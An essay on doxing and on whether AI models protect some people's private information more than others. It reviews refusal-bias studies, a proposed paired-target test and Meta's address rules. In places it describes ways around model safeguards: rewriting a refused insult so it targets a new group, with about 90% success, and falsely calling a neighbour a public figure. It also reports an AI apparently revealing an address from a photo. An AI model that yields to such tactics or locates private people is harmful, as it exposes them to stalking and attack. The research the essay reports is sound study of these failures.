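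Sympathy can also grow with the danger a person is in. Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, ran six experiments with 3,377 participants on reactions to offensive posts (Stanford News, 2018). In some cases one or two people criticised the post's author, and in others a great many did. Participants tended to feel more sympathy for the author when the crowd was large, and to think worse of each critic. The post was equally offensive in both cases, so participants were reacting to what was happening to the author, and a person with thousands of angry critics is probably in more danger than a person with two.

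But this sympathy comes late, because people feel it only after the crowd has formed. It also depends on what observers can see. Suppose the woman in the viral video left an abusive partner last year and moved to another city. Millions of people have watched her shout at a shop assistant, and hardly any of them feel sorry for her. Her former partner now knows which city she lives in and needs only her address to find her. She is as vulnerable as any other survivor, but viewers can't tell that from the video.

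Sympathy can also miss less visible cases. Molas describes a 2018 survey of 2,120 secondary school students in Hong Kong, in which classmates were the most common doxers and did the most harm to victims' mental health. A fifteen-year-old whose classmates have turned on her has no public enemies, and a stranger reading about her would have no feelings about her either way.

The survivor is vulnerable because a particular person wants to find her and she has little protection if he does. For the same reasons, she would need privacy just as much if she were rude, had a criminal record or had marched at the hate rally. Sympathy is useful when it leads someone to ask about such facts, but relying on it does harm when people who feel none assume there is nothing to ask about.

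### Two political exposures

Sympathy is hardest to set aside in politics, so it helps to ask the same questions about two cases where the people being sought had sympathizers on opposite political sides. After Kirk's death, people searched for those whose comments seemed to celebrate or excuse it. During the immigration raids of 2025 and 2026, opponents tried to identify the agents who carried them out.

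| | Posts about Kirk | Immigration agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did people name? | private citizens and public employees, including many teachers | federal officers, many of whom wore masks |
| Who named them? | conservative activists, social media users and an anonymous website | opponents of the raids, including a website run from the Netherlands |
| What did they reveal? | mainly names, employers and the posts | mainly names, photographs and job details, though some people also shared home addresses |
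| What followed? | threats, and punishment at work for more than 600 people, by Reuters' count | threats against agents and their families, according to the Department of Homeland Security |
| Who defended it? | Vice President JD Vance, among others, who urged people to contact employers | activists who argued that officers with the power to detain people must be identifiable |

Of all the people in the table, an agent who has used force is the one with the strongest case for being named. He exercises the government's power over other people, and someone he has injured may need to know who he is to complain or sue. A visible badge number might be enough if his agency investigates complaints properly, but his name matters more if it doesn't.

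Most of the people who posted about Kirk had no such power. A nurse who wrote that she would refuse to treat his supporters would have given her hospital a good reason to act, but a cruel joke about his death would not have shown that patients were at risk, however much it upset people who were grieving. Some of the people exposed had only criticised Kirk's views. Teachers and police officers are harder cases, because they have some power over the people they might despise.

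These answers don't consistently favour one side. They allow people to name an agent who has hurt someone and to complain about the nurse who threatened to neglect patients, but not to publish a list of everyone who works for the agency. They don't justify revealing anyone's address. The danger to agents is real. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* describes an attack in September 2025 in which a gunman fired at an immigration office in Dallas and hit three detainees, two of whom died. He didn't need a home address to find the office, but the next attacker might prefer to target agents at home, where there are no guards.

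We can't tell from the table which group suffered more, because Reuters counted punishments at work while the Department of Homeland Security reported threats. The department also had a political interest in how the public saw its agents.

AI has made the second case worse at least once. In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis. The officer's face was partly covered in the videos, so people asked Grok and other AI tools to remove the mask. An image generator can only invent a face that fits the visible parts, but the result looks as convincing as a photograph. People online attached a name to one of these faces and accused at least two men who happened to have that name. One ran a newspaper in Minneapolis, and the other owned a gun shop in Missouri.

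The engineering professor whom people mistook for a marcher in Charlottesville looked a little like the man in the photograph, but in this case there was no real face to compare. This should especially worry anyone who thinks the officer deserved exposure, because the search for him led people to attack two men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

### Protecting addresses by occupation

Some American laws protect the addresses of people in particular jobs. The best known, New Jersey's Daniel's Law, followed an attack on the family of Esther Salas, a federal judge in the state. In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared in a case before her came to her home dressed as a delivery driver, killed her son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. New Jersey passed the law four months later. It lets current and retired judges, prosecutors and police officers require websites and data brokers to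 stop publishing their home addresses and unlisted telephone numbers. A company that doesn't comply within ten business days can owe $1,000 for each violation.

New Jersey's Supreme Court considered how the law applies to journalists in *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025). The editor of a local news website had found that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. He got the exact address through a public records request and wanted to publish it. The justices accepted that he had obtained it lawfully and that the director's distance from the city was a matter of public concern, but they ruled against him because he could make his point by naming the town. So despite *Cox*, an American court may let a state stop even a journalist with a newsworthy story from publishing an address.

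The law has an advantage over sympathy because it protects people partly according to the risk they face. Judges and police officers make enemies by doing their jobs, and the law protects them whether or not anyone likes their decisions.

But occupation is only a rough guide to danger. A retired officer who has never received a threat qualifies, while the woman in the viral video doesn't, even if she receives hundreds. New Jersey's original law also left out state legislators, who do the same job Hortman did. Politics probably explains some of these choices, since police officers and judges have organisations that can lobby for them, unlike strangers who become infamous overnight. Sympathy mattered too, as it took the murder of a judge's son to get the law passed.

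New Jersey had good reason to keep its list of protected jobs fairly short, because its law punishes people for publishing true information and the state has to justify each restriction. A developer doesn't have to do that, so its model can withhold a home address without checking whether the person is a judge.

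## Do AI models protect some people more than others?

The most direct test would ask a model for the same private fact about two people who differ only in fame, conduct or politics, but nobody seems to have published one. The existing evidence comes from related tests. Researchers have measured how often models reveal public figures' details, guess a stranger's race from a name, or write insults about one group but not another, and have studied how models judge people with bad reputations. Only the first two kinds of test involve personal information about individuals, and the researchers weren't trying to find out whom models protect best.

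### Details of real people

In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures. The 28 were technology executives, athletes, actors, musicians, authors, federal judges and politicians. The researchers told the model not to search the web, so its answers came from its training data. It gave a precise birthday 100% of the time, a consistent email address 58% of the time and a consistent home address 54% of the time. Repeating the same address probably means the model memorised something, though the address can still be wrong.

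These rates combine all seven occupations, so they don't show whether Llama protected judges better than actors. An average of four people per occupation would be too few to tell anyway. The sample also contained no private people. Llama would probably reveal fewer of their addresses, but perhaps only because it had never memorised them. Differences in memorisation may also explain the gap between birthdays and addresses, since Ha and colleagues found birthdays about twice as often as home addresses in a large collection of web text that developers often use for training.

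The researchers' remedy could create another inequality. Their tool, Whiteout, needs only about ten training examples to make a model link a person to a false birthday or a nonexistent address. But it protects one person at a time, after that person has discovered the leak and someone has verified the request. A senator with a staff is more likely to get through this process than the woman in the viral video.

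*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) came closer to measuring unequal refusals. The researchers gave three models the names of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters who had reported their race to the state, and asked for each voter's race. Among voters in the four main categories, Qwen 2.5 7B (a small model that the researchers ran on their own computer) gave a usable answer for 95.6%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for 90.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for only 50.5%. Claude refused outright for about 21%, and most of its remaining responses were "Unknown".

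Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly for that reason, its labels made the age gap between White and Black voters look six years wider than the true gap of 4.3 years. The pattern probably wasn't an attempt to protect older Black voters' privacy. Pipal and colleagues expected refusals to come from both safety training and uncertainty about ambiguous names, and people whose names are hard to classify avoid this kind of guess by luck. Still, the result shows that a model can treat people unequally without anyone writing a rule that mentions them.

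An unusual name can also leave someone with less protection. Software that removes names from a document protects only the people whose names it recognises. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests models on ambiguous names and warns of uneven privacy protection for people whose names don't follow the patterns of dominant languages.

### Insults about groups

There is more evidence about requests for abuse. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 harmful requests from an existing collection and rewrote each one to target 41 different groups in turn, which gave 32,800 requests. One asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology companies, and the other versions asked for the same essay about Mexicans, Muslims and so on. They sent the requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B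 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran Gemini with two safety settings.

| Attribute | Groups the models protected most | Groups the models protected least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | transgender men and women | men, women |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | varied by model | heterosexual people |

The models refused most of the requests for every group. Human annotators checked 500 answers, and about 86% were refusals. But the differences between groups were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that harmful content about dominant groups gets past safeguards more often.

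That fits most of the table, but Taoists aren't a dominant group in the English-speaking world, and women got about as little protection as men. Perhaps the models learned to be more careful about the groups that people abuse most often online. The experiment doesn't test what causes the differences.

Unequal refusals also left a loophole. When Llama refused to write something about one group but wrote it about another, the researchers asked it to rewrite the text with the first group as the target. Annotators judged about 90% of these attempts successful.

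None of this shows that a model would guard a Mexican woman's address more carefully than a Canadian woman's. Khorramrouz and Levy's requests named the group, while a request for an address usually names only a person, so the model would have to guess her group. The reasons for refusing also differ, because an insult does harm through what it says about a group and an address through what a stranger can do with it. Developers may have trained models on separate examples of each, so a model could be biased about one and fair about the other.

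The loophole is more likely to apply to other models. If a model protects public figures less than private people, a requester can try to get around the stronger protection by claiming that his neighbour is a public figure.

### Calling the target a villain

A requester can also try to change how the model sees the target's character. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a person's reputation affects the judgments of 21 models. In each of 43,200 prompts, one person either gave something up to help another or refused to help. The prompt gave the second person a good or bad reputation and asked the model to judge the first person.

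When the second person had a good reputation, every model except the old and small Llama 2 7B largely agreed that helping was good and refusing was bad. The models disagreed when the second person had a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four rules from the theory of cooperation.

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing to help a bad person is | Models close to it |
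|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | good | bad | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Simple standing | good | good | GPT-4o |
| Shunning | bad | bad | none, though Gemma 2 27B mixed it with image score |
| Stern judging | bad | good | Llama 3.3 70B |

Most models fell between the first two rules, and newer versions tended to be closer to the second, under which nobody owes a bad person any help. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models also gave somewhat different judgments depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

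Refusing to help someone is much milder than revealing where they live, so we can't conclude that these models would expose a person with a bad reputation. But the models changed their view of what treatment was acceptable after reading that a person was bad, and a requester can easily write that. The effect seems fixable, because when the researchers told several models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image score, which ignores the second person's reputation. A developer could try a similar instruction for privacy requests.

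Models seem less likely than people to attribute bad motives to someone unprompted. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports them. When people explained his behaviour in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on what he did. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers.

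Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, and the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When the added sentence was about him moving an armchair, the figure stayed between 0% and 7%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the rise. In a similar story about a doctor, they also searched the model's internal activity for a suspicion of malice that didn't appear in its answers. They found none, though their method could have missed some kinds of signal. Four Claude models, whose internal activity they couldn't examine, also rated malicious motives lower than people did.

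A requester who describes the target as a villain usually supplies this kind of reason. A model given only a description of the viral video may assume that the woman was having a terrible day. If the requester adds that she has hated the shop assistant for years, the model will probably conclude that she acted out of malice, although it has no more evidence than before. Wu and Shi didn't test whether a model that believes someone is malicious protects that person's privacy less. OpenAI's rule has no exception for bad people, but models don't always follow their developers' rules.

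The same charity could also help a dangerous requester, such as a stalker who asks politely for an old friend's address.

### Do models agree with people about what is private?

A model could treat everyone the same and still judge privacy differently from most people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 13 models and 677 people from 45 countries to rate how private each of 250 human-written texts was, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The texts included emails, medical questions and online confessions.

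The larger models came close to the average human rating but matched individual people less well, partly because people disagreed with each other. Their overall agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Models were also more cautious than people, choosing 3 and 4 more often and 1 and 2 less often.

The three OpenAI models agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.98). OpenAI therefore applies one view of privacy when answering questions for hundreds of millions of people, and does so far more uniformly than any large group of people would.

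*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) looked at a harder task, in which an AI agent writes a message for a user and may include something it should have left out. In the study, 599 people compared pairs of these messages and marked any leaks. The researchers also carefully labelled 60 messages themselves, then used a similar scale to check who agreed with their labels.

| Who judged the messages | Agreement with the researchers about leaks |
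|---|---|
| The majority of the human annotators | 0.62 |
| Four models, on average | 0.45 |
| The best of the four, GPT-5.5 | 0.59 |
| The four models after reading people's comments on the other message in the pair | 0.54 |

Models judge leaks less reliably than a group of people does, though the best model came close. Human examples help. With only 60 messages, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

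Neither study varied how famous or well liked the person was, so a model could match the average human rating on every text and still protect a beloved actor's address more than a hated actor's.

Closer agreement with people would not prove a model right either. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise researchers for treating people's preferences as privacy norms. For example, people may dislike a disclosure that serves public health even though it fits the purpose of health care. The opposite mistake, approving of a disclosure that does harm, is more worrying here. If most people were happy to see the marcher's address published, a model that agreed with them would score well and put him in danger.

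### The political worry

Conservatives and progressives often disagree about who has done wrong, who is powerful and which controversies matter. A model that gives people less privacy for any of these reasons has to take a side, at least implicitly. It could learn which side to take from the web text in its training data, the people who rated its answers, or the developer's rules.

The two anonymous accounts, one ridiculing progressive teachers and the other conservative clergy, show how this might happen. A model might treat one writer as an influential figure whom the public should be able to identify, and the other as a private citizen expressing opinions. Either answer could sound reasonable by itself, so a user would notice the bias only by asking about both. Most users would ask only about the writer they dislike.

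AI companies test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

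Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides of the same issue. One pair might ask a model to defend the Democratic approach to health care and then the Republican one. A grader checked whether both answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model as the main grader, so the small differences near the top don't mean much.

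Both tests concern political arguments and include no requests for the addresses, health information or criminal records of people on opposite sides. A model could therefore do well on both and still protect one side's activists better than the other's.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells U.S. agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't set a test for privacy requests, but a developer that told its model to protect only one party's politicians would presumably break this rule. If the model had picked up the same behavior from web text, the developer might not be in violation, because nobody intended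 it.

Newer research complicates the idea that models simply share their makers' politics. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. When either the requester or the target came from the United States or an allied country and the other came from China or one of its allies, swapping their nationalities changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

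That small gap ran in the same direction for American and Chinese models, which were both somewhat more willing to help weaken a target on the American side. The size of the target mattered much more. Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. If privacy requests worked similarly, a model might refuse to compile a list of every agent in an immigration office but agree to find one agent's address. Martorell and colleagues didn't test privacy requests, and the requests they did test mentioned no harmful methods.

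Evidence about the American left and right is more limited. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combined political questions with invented biographies. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative and 21.2% when it suggested a liberal. For a second Llama model, the rates were 13.5% and 3.1%. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger gap between races, at 17 points. But the questions didn't ask for private facts about the people in the biographies. The results may mean that conservatives get less help when they ask questions, but they don't show how well models protect conservatives' privacy when someone else asks about them.

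### A paired-target test

Researchers could directly measure how well a model protects different targets with a *paired-target test*, which sends the model the same request about two comparable people who differ in one respect. Suppose they invent two state legislators, one conservative and one progressive, and give the model a search tool that returns made-up web pages, including a page with each legislator's home address. They ask for each address in 200 separate conversations. The model refuses 92% of the requests about one legislator and 78% of those about the other.

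The difference is 14 percentage points. To see how much of it could be luck, the researchers calculate its standard error:

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 7 points here, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 21 points. Luck is a poor explanation for the observed gap. With only 20 requests about each legislator, the margin would be about 22 points, and the same gap could easily be luck. The researchers would need about 3,400 requests about each legislator to reduce the margin to 1.7 points, the size of the largest gap in Martorell and colleagues' nationality test.

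If the researchers use the same 200 wordings for both legislators, they can also count how often the answer changes. Suppose the model refuses 32 wordings only for the first legislator and 4 only for the second. Martorell and colleagues' measure of bias divides the difference between these counts by their sum, which gives (32 − 4) / (32 + 4), or about 0.78. A score of 0 means the changes went both ways equally often, and 1 means they all favoured the first legislator. This measure can reveal a consistent lean even when a model refuses so rarely that the two refusal rates look almost the same.

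The result is only as good as the match between the two legislators.

| What to match | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Fame and office | the model may treat one legislator as more of a public figure |
| Name, gender and apparent ethnicity | the model may react to these and not to politics |
| Past conduct | an accusation against one legislator may explain the gap |
| Known threats | the model may have a good reason to protect one legislator more |
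| Available information | the model may fail to find one address, which isn't the same as withholding it |
| The request | a different wording or stated purpose may cause the refusal |
| The model | a new version, or different tools, may change the answers |

The simplest way to match all of this is to use one biography and change only the party. The researchers should then repeat the test with many biographies, because the model might be reacting to something peculiar in any one of them. For example, a very progressive hometown would make the conservative version of the person unusual. Even two hundred conversations about that pair wouldn't show how the model treats conservatives and progressives in general.

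The effect of fame is harder to isolate than the effect of political party. A famous actor has more web pages about him, more fans and more stalkers than an unknown one, and the model may have memorised facts about him. Researchers can hold the web pages constant for invented people, but if an "internationally famous actor" doesn't appear in the model's training data, the model may treat him as possibly fictional. Testing models on real people avoids this problem but risks exposing those people's personal information. Ha and colleagues deleted their results immediately after the experiment, and other researchers could do the same or recruit volunteers.

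Counting only refusals would also miss a lot. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates refusals from answers that quietly leave things out when models describe political figures. Privacy tests also need to look for refusals that still reveal private information, such as an answer that declines to give an address and then mentions the street. Graders shouldn't know the legislator's party. The researchers should also ask for each legislator's office number and voting record, since a model could also be unfair by withholding one politician's public record.

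If the model refuses equally often for both legislators, that is good evidence that party makes little difference, but it doesn't prove that the model follows the right rule. A model that gave out both addresses every time would also show no difference, as would one that never revealed how either legislator had voted. Biases can also cancel out in the averages, for example if a model protects conservative women and progressive men more than progressive women and conservative men.

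Unequal refusal is sometimes correct. If researchers asked a model about the old fraud convictions of a senator and of a man who had lived quietly for twenty years, the model should refuse more often for the man. A paired-target test can show that a difference in role changed the answer, but someone still has to judge whether that change was right.

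## Which rule should a model follow?

A developer needs a rule that its model can apply within seconds, usually without knowing who is asking. The four rules below cover most positions on fame, conduct and privacy. All four allow a model to share contact details that people publish for customers or constituents, such as an estate agent's office number, but require it to refuse anyone who announces a plan to hurt the person they are asking about.

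### Four rules

| Rule | What the model does | What it has to decide about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | treats each type of information the same way for everyone: it releases work records and withholds home addresses, health conditions and convictions | nothing |
| Fame | releases anything in public sources about a public figure, and follows the uniform rule for everyone else | whether the person is a public figure |
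| News | releases a fact if it is relevant to a matter of public concern and the intrusion isn't greatly out of proportion to its relevance | what the public may legitimately want to know about the person, and often whether they did wrong |
| Role | releases facts that bear on a public role, and withholds locating and intimate information about everyone, with narrow exceptions | which public role the person has, and whether the fact bears on it |

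The news rule uses the California Supreme Court's test from Ruth Shulman's case. OpenAI's rule is closest to the role rule, although its exception for public figures could make it a mild version of the fame rule.

The role rule needs some definitions before a model can apply it. A public role is a public office, or work for which someone seeks the public's trust or attention, such as acting in films or selling investments. If someone holds or seeks public office, any conviction they have is role-linked. Anyone else's conviction is role-linked only if it concerns their public role.

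The exceptions also have to be specific. The model may give the address of an official residence. It may report that an illness stops an office-holder from doing the job, but no other medical history. It may correct a public lie that benefited the target, such as Naomi Campbell's denial that she took drugs, as long as the correction doesn't reveal where anyone lives.

### The 24 requests

Each cell in this table lists the rules under which a model would answer. A question mark means the facts given are not enough to determine whether the model would answer under that rule.

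| Person | Work record | Home address | Health condition | Past convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | all four | fame, news? | fame; news and role if it affects her work | fame, news, role |
| Film actor | all four | fame | fame | fame, news? |
| Person in a viral video | uniform, fame | fame? | fame?, news? | fame?, news? |
| Man with an old fraud conviction | uniform, fame | none | none | news? |
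| Marcher at a hate rally | uniform, fame, news? | fame? | fame? | fame?, news? |
| Private neighbour | uniform, fame | none | none | none |

The four rules clearly agree in only seven of the 24 cells.

The first column shows a weakness of the uniform rule. A model that has to treat everyone's work record alike must either hide how the senator voted or tell strangers where the woman in the video works, which is nearly all someone needs to try to get her fired. Under the role rule, the model can release the senator's record and withhold the woman's employer. If the marcher turned out to be a police officer, the model would release his disciplinary record, as it would for an officer who hadn't marched.

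A model would give out the actor's address only under the fame rule. Under that rule it might also give out the marcher's, depending on how many people have to recognise someone before he counts as a public figure. The news rule does not settle whether a model should give out the senator's address, because a requester can always suggest a reason why it matters, for example that a lobbyist paid for the house.

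The senator and the actor differ in the health column because her dementia would affect how she governs, while his would affect a film studio and its insurers. The news rule gives no firm answer for the woman in the video, even if dementia would explain her outburst.

Under the uniform rule, a model couldn't tell voters that the senator had a conviction for taking bribes, which seems clearly wrong. The man with the fraud conviction is a harder case, because the news rule depends on whether a twenty-year-old crime still concerns the public. Under the role rule, the model declines to discuss his convictions, just as it does with the neighbour's.

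### Verdicts and facts

People who disagree about whether the marcher is wicked can agree that he holds no public office, so a model can apply the role rule without judging his character. The uniform rule doesn't even require the model to know his job.

Under the news rule, the model has to decide whether his conduct makes him a proper subject of public interest. That is harder to decide for someone who blocks the entrance to an abortion clinic or an oil refinery than for someone at a hate rally, because the answer will often depend on the politics of whoever gives it. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). A company whose model revealed the convictions of only one side's protesters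 might face that accusation.

Applying the fame rule requires judgment as well as facts, because there is no agreement on how much attention makes someone a public figure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced this problem when it tried to write a rule about home addresses.

### Meta's rule on home addresses

In 2021 Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, for advice on its rule about home addresses. Meta banned users from sharing other people's home addresses unless the addresses were "publicly available". It asked which sources should make an address count as public, and whether it should remove some addresses even when they were public elsewhere.

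Its existing test was mechanical. Moderators treated an address as public if at least five news outlets had published it, or if it appeared in certain sources, such as court records, business licences or sex offender registers. Property deeds and estate agents' advertisements didn't count, although anyone could read them.

The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01 on the Sharing of Private Residential Information*, published in 2022, told Meta to abolish the exception. The board reasoned that finding a public record takes effort, while a post on social media can quickly spread the same address to a huge audience. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar argument about practical obscurity. The board also thought the five-outlet test was easy to cheat, since someone could invent news articles containing the address. Moderators who applied the test also didn't consider how dangerous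 the post was. The board considered milder remedies, such as warning screens or showing the posts to fewer people, but decided they wouldn't prevent the harm.

The board accepted that this would limit some journalism. Reporters who investigate corruption or money laundering sometimes need to identify a house, and they might leave out details to keep Meta from removing their articles. Meta could make an exception for newsworthy posts, but it told the board that it had done so for privacy violations only about five times in the previous year.

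The Oversight Board therefore proposed a separate exception for pictures of a house that is the subject of a news story. Its examples were a politician accused of embezzlement who has bought a lavish house, a candidate who lives outside the area they want to represent, and a campaigner for lower carbon emissions who owns homes with a large carbon footprint. In each case, readers can learn what matters about the house without its exact address.

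That compromise is less safe now than in 2022. Grok gave out what appeared to be Dave Portnoy's address after a user asked about a photograph of his lawn. A model that follows the role rule therefore has to refuse to locate a private home from a photograph, even if a newspaper had good reason to print the picture.

The board thought users organising protests should be able to share the address of an official residence, such as 10 Downing Street or the White House, because leaders work there and have state security. It didn't extend this to officials' private homes, where families and neighbours would share the risk and there might be no guards. Protesters can still go to the official's workplace.

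The board considered allowing protests outside the homes of all adult public figures. It rejected this partly because Meta's definition of a public figure was so broad that it could include journalists, election officials and abortion providers. The board concluded that Meta couldn't sort "worthy and unworthy targets". A chatbot is even less able to do so, because it often has only the requester's description of the person.

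### What Meta adopted

Meta replied in April 2022 in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on Sharing Residential Information*. The last column below is based on *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta's list of its responses, updated in August 2026.

| The board's advice | Meta's response | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End the exception for publicly available addresses | accepted | complete |
| Allow pictures of a house that is the focus of a news story, except to organise a protest there | accepted | complete |
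| Allow the addresses of high-ranking officials' official residences | accepted | complete |
| Let users reshare an address if the resident consents | declined, because Meta can't reliably check consent | no further action |
| Create a channel for victims of doxing, including people who don't use Meta's platforms | declined | no further action |
| Publish figures on how Meta enforces its privacy rules | declined | no further action |

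Meta's current *Privacy Violations* text resembles the role rule in several ways. Users may not post or ask for anyone's private home address, whether a senator's or a neighbour's, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. When someone is organising a protest or surveillance, the ban also covers the street, the postcode and the name of any town with fewer than 50,000 residents. The policy gives medical information taken from official records the same protection whoever it concerns. Meta also bans hacked material about both public figures and private people, and has dropped an earlier exception for newsworthy leaks.

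Part of the old approach remains in the policy's introduction, which states that private information may become public through news coverage or court filings, and that Meta may then let users post it. This is hard to reconcile with abolishing the exception for addresses. A model given both passages might follow either.

### The torn passport

In a later case, Meta did judge whether an individual post was newsworthy. In August 2025 a German news agency posted a picture of a torn Russian passport with its owner's personal details showing. Russia had convicted the man of treason and later released him in a prisoner exchange. He had torn up the passport at a press event in protest against Russia.

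Meta's rules forbid users from sharing passport details, including their own, but its specialists left up the post showing the man's passport because they considered it newsworthy. The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026) upheld that decision. The majority thought the man had chosen publicity and should be free to accept the risk. The minority pointed out that if the passport had burned as he intended, nobody could have read his details, so tearing it up was weak evidence that he consented to their publication.

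Both readings are reasonable, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot could apply the news rule reliably in seconds. The board's members had the same facts and could question Meta about them, but they reached opposite conclusions.

Meta warned the Oversight Board that it could not reliably make such judgments across billions of posts, and that malicious users would claim to be protesting. It had allowed posts as newsworthy only 44 times in the year to June 2025, across all its rules. The board responded with a narrower proposal to let adults post their own details as part of political speech. In August 2026 Meta agreed to do this in part, but refused to explain how it weighs considerations when deciding what is newsworthy.

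The case also showed that Meta had no software dedicated to detecting personal details in posts, so its written rule is poor evidence of how many addresses it removes.

### What can be said for each rule

The uniform rule's best feature is that a requester can't change a model's answer by describing his neighbour as a senator or a swindler. But a model following the rule must also withhold a corrupt minister's convictions, just as it does for the man with the old fraud conviction. It must also refuse to help a political scientist count how many legislators have criminal records, even though the records are public.

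Defenders of the fame rule can argue that scrutiny often starts with a fact that seems irrelevant. A reporter may notice an official's expensive house long before anyone can prove who paid for it. If people have to justify each question in advance, the official has an advantage, because he knows what he is hiding and they don't. This is a good reason to let reporters look widely, but not to tell anyone who asks where the official's children live. Doing that would make the people with the most enemies the easiest to find. A developer could exclude addresses from the fame rule, but the model would still reveal the actor's illness to people who have no use for it.

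The news rule works best for people who hold no office but whose conduct affects others. Suppose a little-known landlord has convictions for letting gas boilers leak in his flats, and a family is about to rent from him. The uniform rule would have the model withhold the convictions from the family, and so would the fame rule, because he isn't famous. The role rule protects the family only if letting flats counts as a public role. Under the news rule, the model can disclose the convictions because they bear on the tenants' safety.

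The requester can supply the relevance himself, for example by writing that the marcher teaches at his daughter's school and asking the model to confirm it. If the model searches for the marcher's employer before deciding whether the question is legitimate, even a careful answer may reveal the employer. The model may also accept a sympathetic story from one requester and reject a clumsier but honest one from another.

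Under the role rule, most of a model's mistakes do little harm. If a model wrongly accepts a requester's claim that his neighbour is a senator, it may look for a voting record that doesn't exist, but it still won't give him her address. Convictions are the exception, because a false claim that the man with the fraud conviction is running for the council could lead the model to reveal the conviction. The model should therefore confirm the role from an official source, such as a list of candidates, rather than rely on the requester.

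The role rule's most serious drawback is that it keeps protected information from people who need it for good reasons. A tenant may need her former landlord's home address to serve court papers, and a reporter may need to visit a house to check who lives there. A model following the role rule refuses both, and so does one following the uniform rule.

### When relevance is disputed

Deciding which information bears on a person's role isn't always neutral. Suppose a senator misses most votes for three months and her office blames a bad back. Her opponents suspect a stroke and ask a chatbot to assess videos of her speaking. Her supporters think her health is private.

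The missed votes and her office's explanation both concern her work, so the model can report them without taking a side. It shouldn't diagnose her from videos, because a wrong guess would spread a false rumour and even a correct one would reveal more than voters need. If reliable reporting later establishes that she can no longer follow a debate, the model should report that.

Hypocrisy is a harder case. Suppose a congressman who votes to restrict abortion once paid for a girlfriend to have one. Some voters would consider this decisive. Others would reply that a law can be right even if the person voting for it has broken its principles. If he had publicly denied ever being involved in an abortion, the exception for public lies would let the model correct him, though it still shouldn't name the woman, because this is her medical history too.

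If he had never discussed his own life, the role rule would keep the payment private, while the news rule would probably reveal it. Voters who care about hypocrisy would lose out under the role rule, though a newspaper could still investigate and publish the story. If he then resigned over it, the model couldn't explain his resignation without mentioning the payment, so it should treat the published account as part of the history of his office.

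The same reasoning has to apply to his opponents. A congresswoman who campaigns against private schools may be paying for her son to attend one. If she has claimed otherwise in public, the model can correct the claim, but it shouldn't name the school, because that would tell strangers where to find the boy.

### Safeguards outside the model

A strict rule is easier to defend if people with good reasons for wanting information have another way to get it. A developer could run a separate service for journalists, researchers and people who serve legal papers. Users would have to prove their identity and say what they were investigating, and the service would record their searches. A reporter who wanted to know whether a lobbyist had bought the senator's house could use it to search property records that are off limits in the ordinary chatbot.

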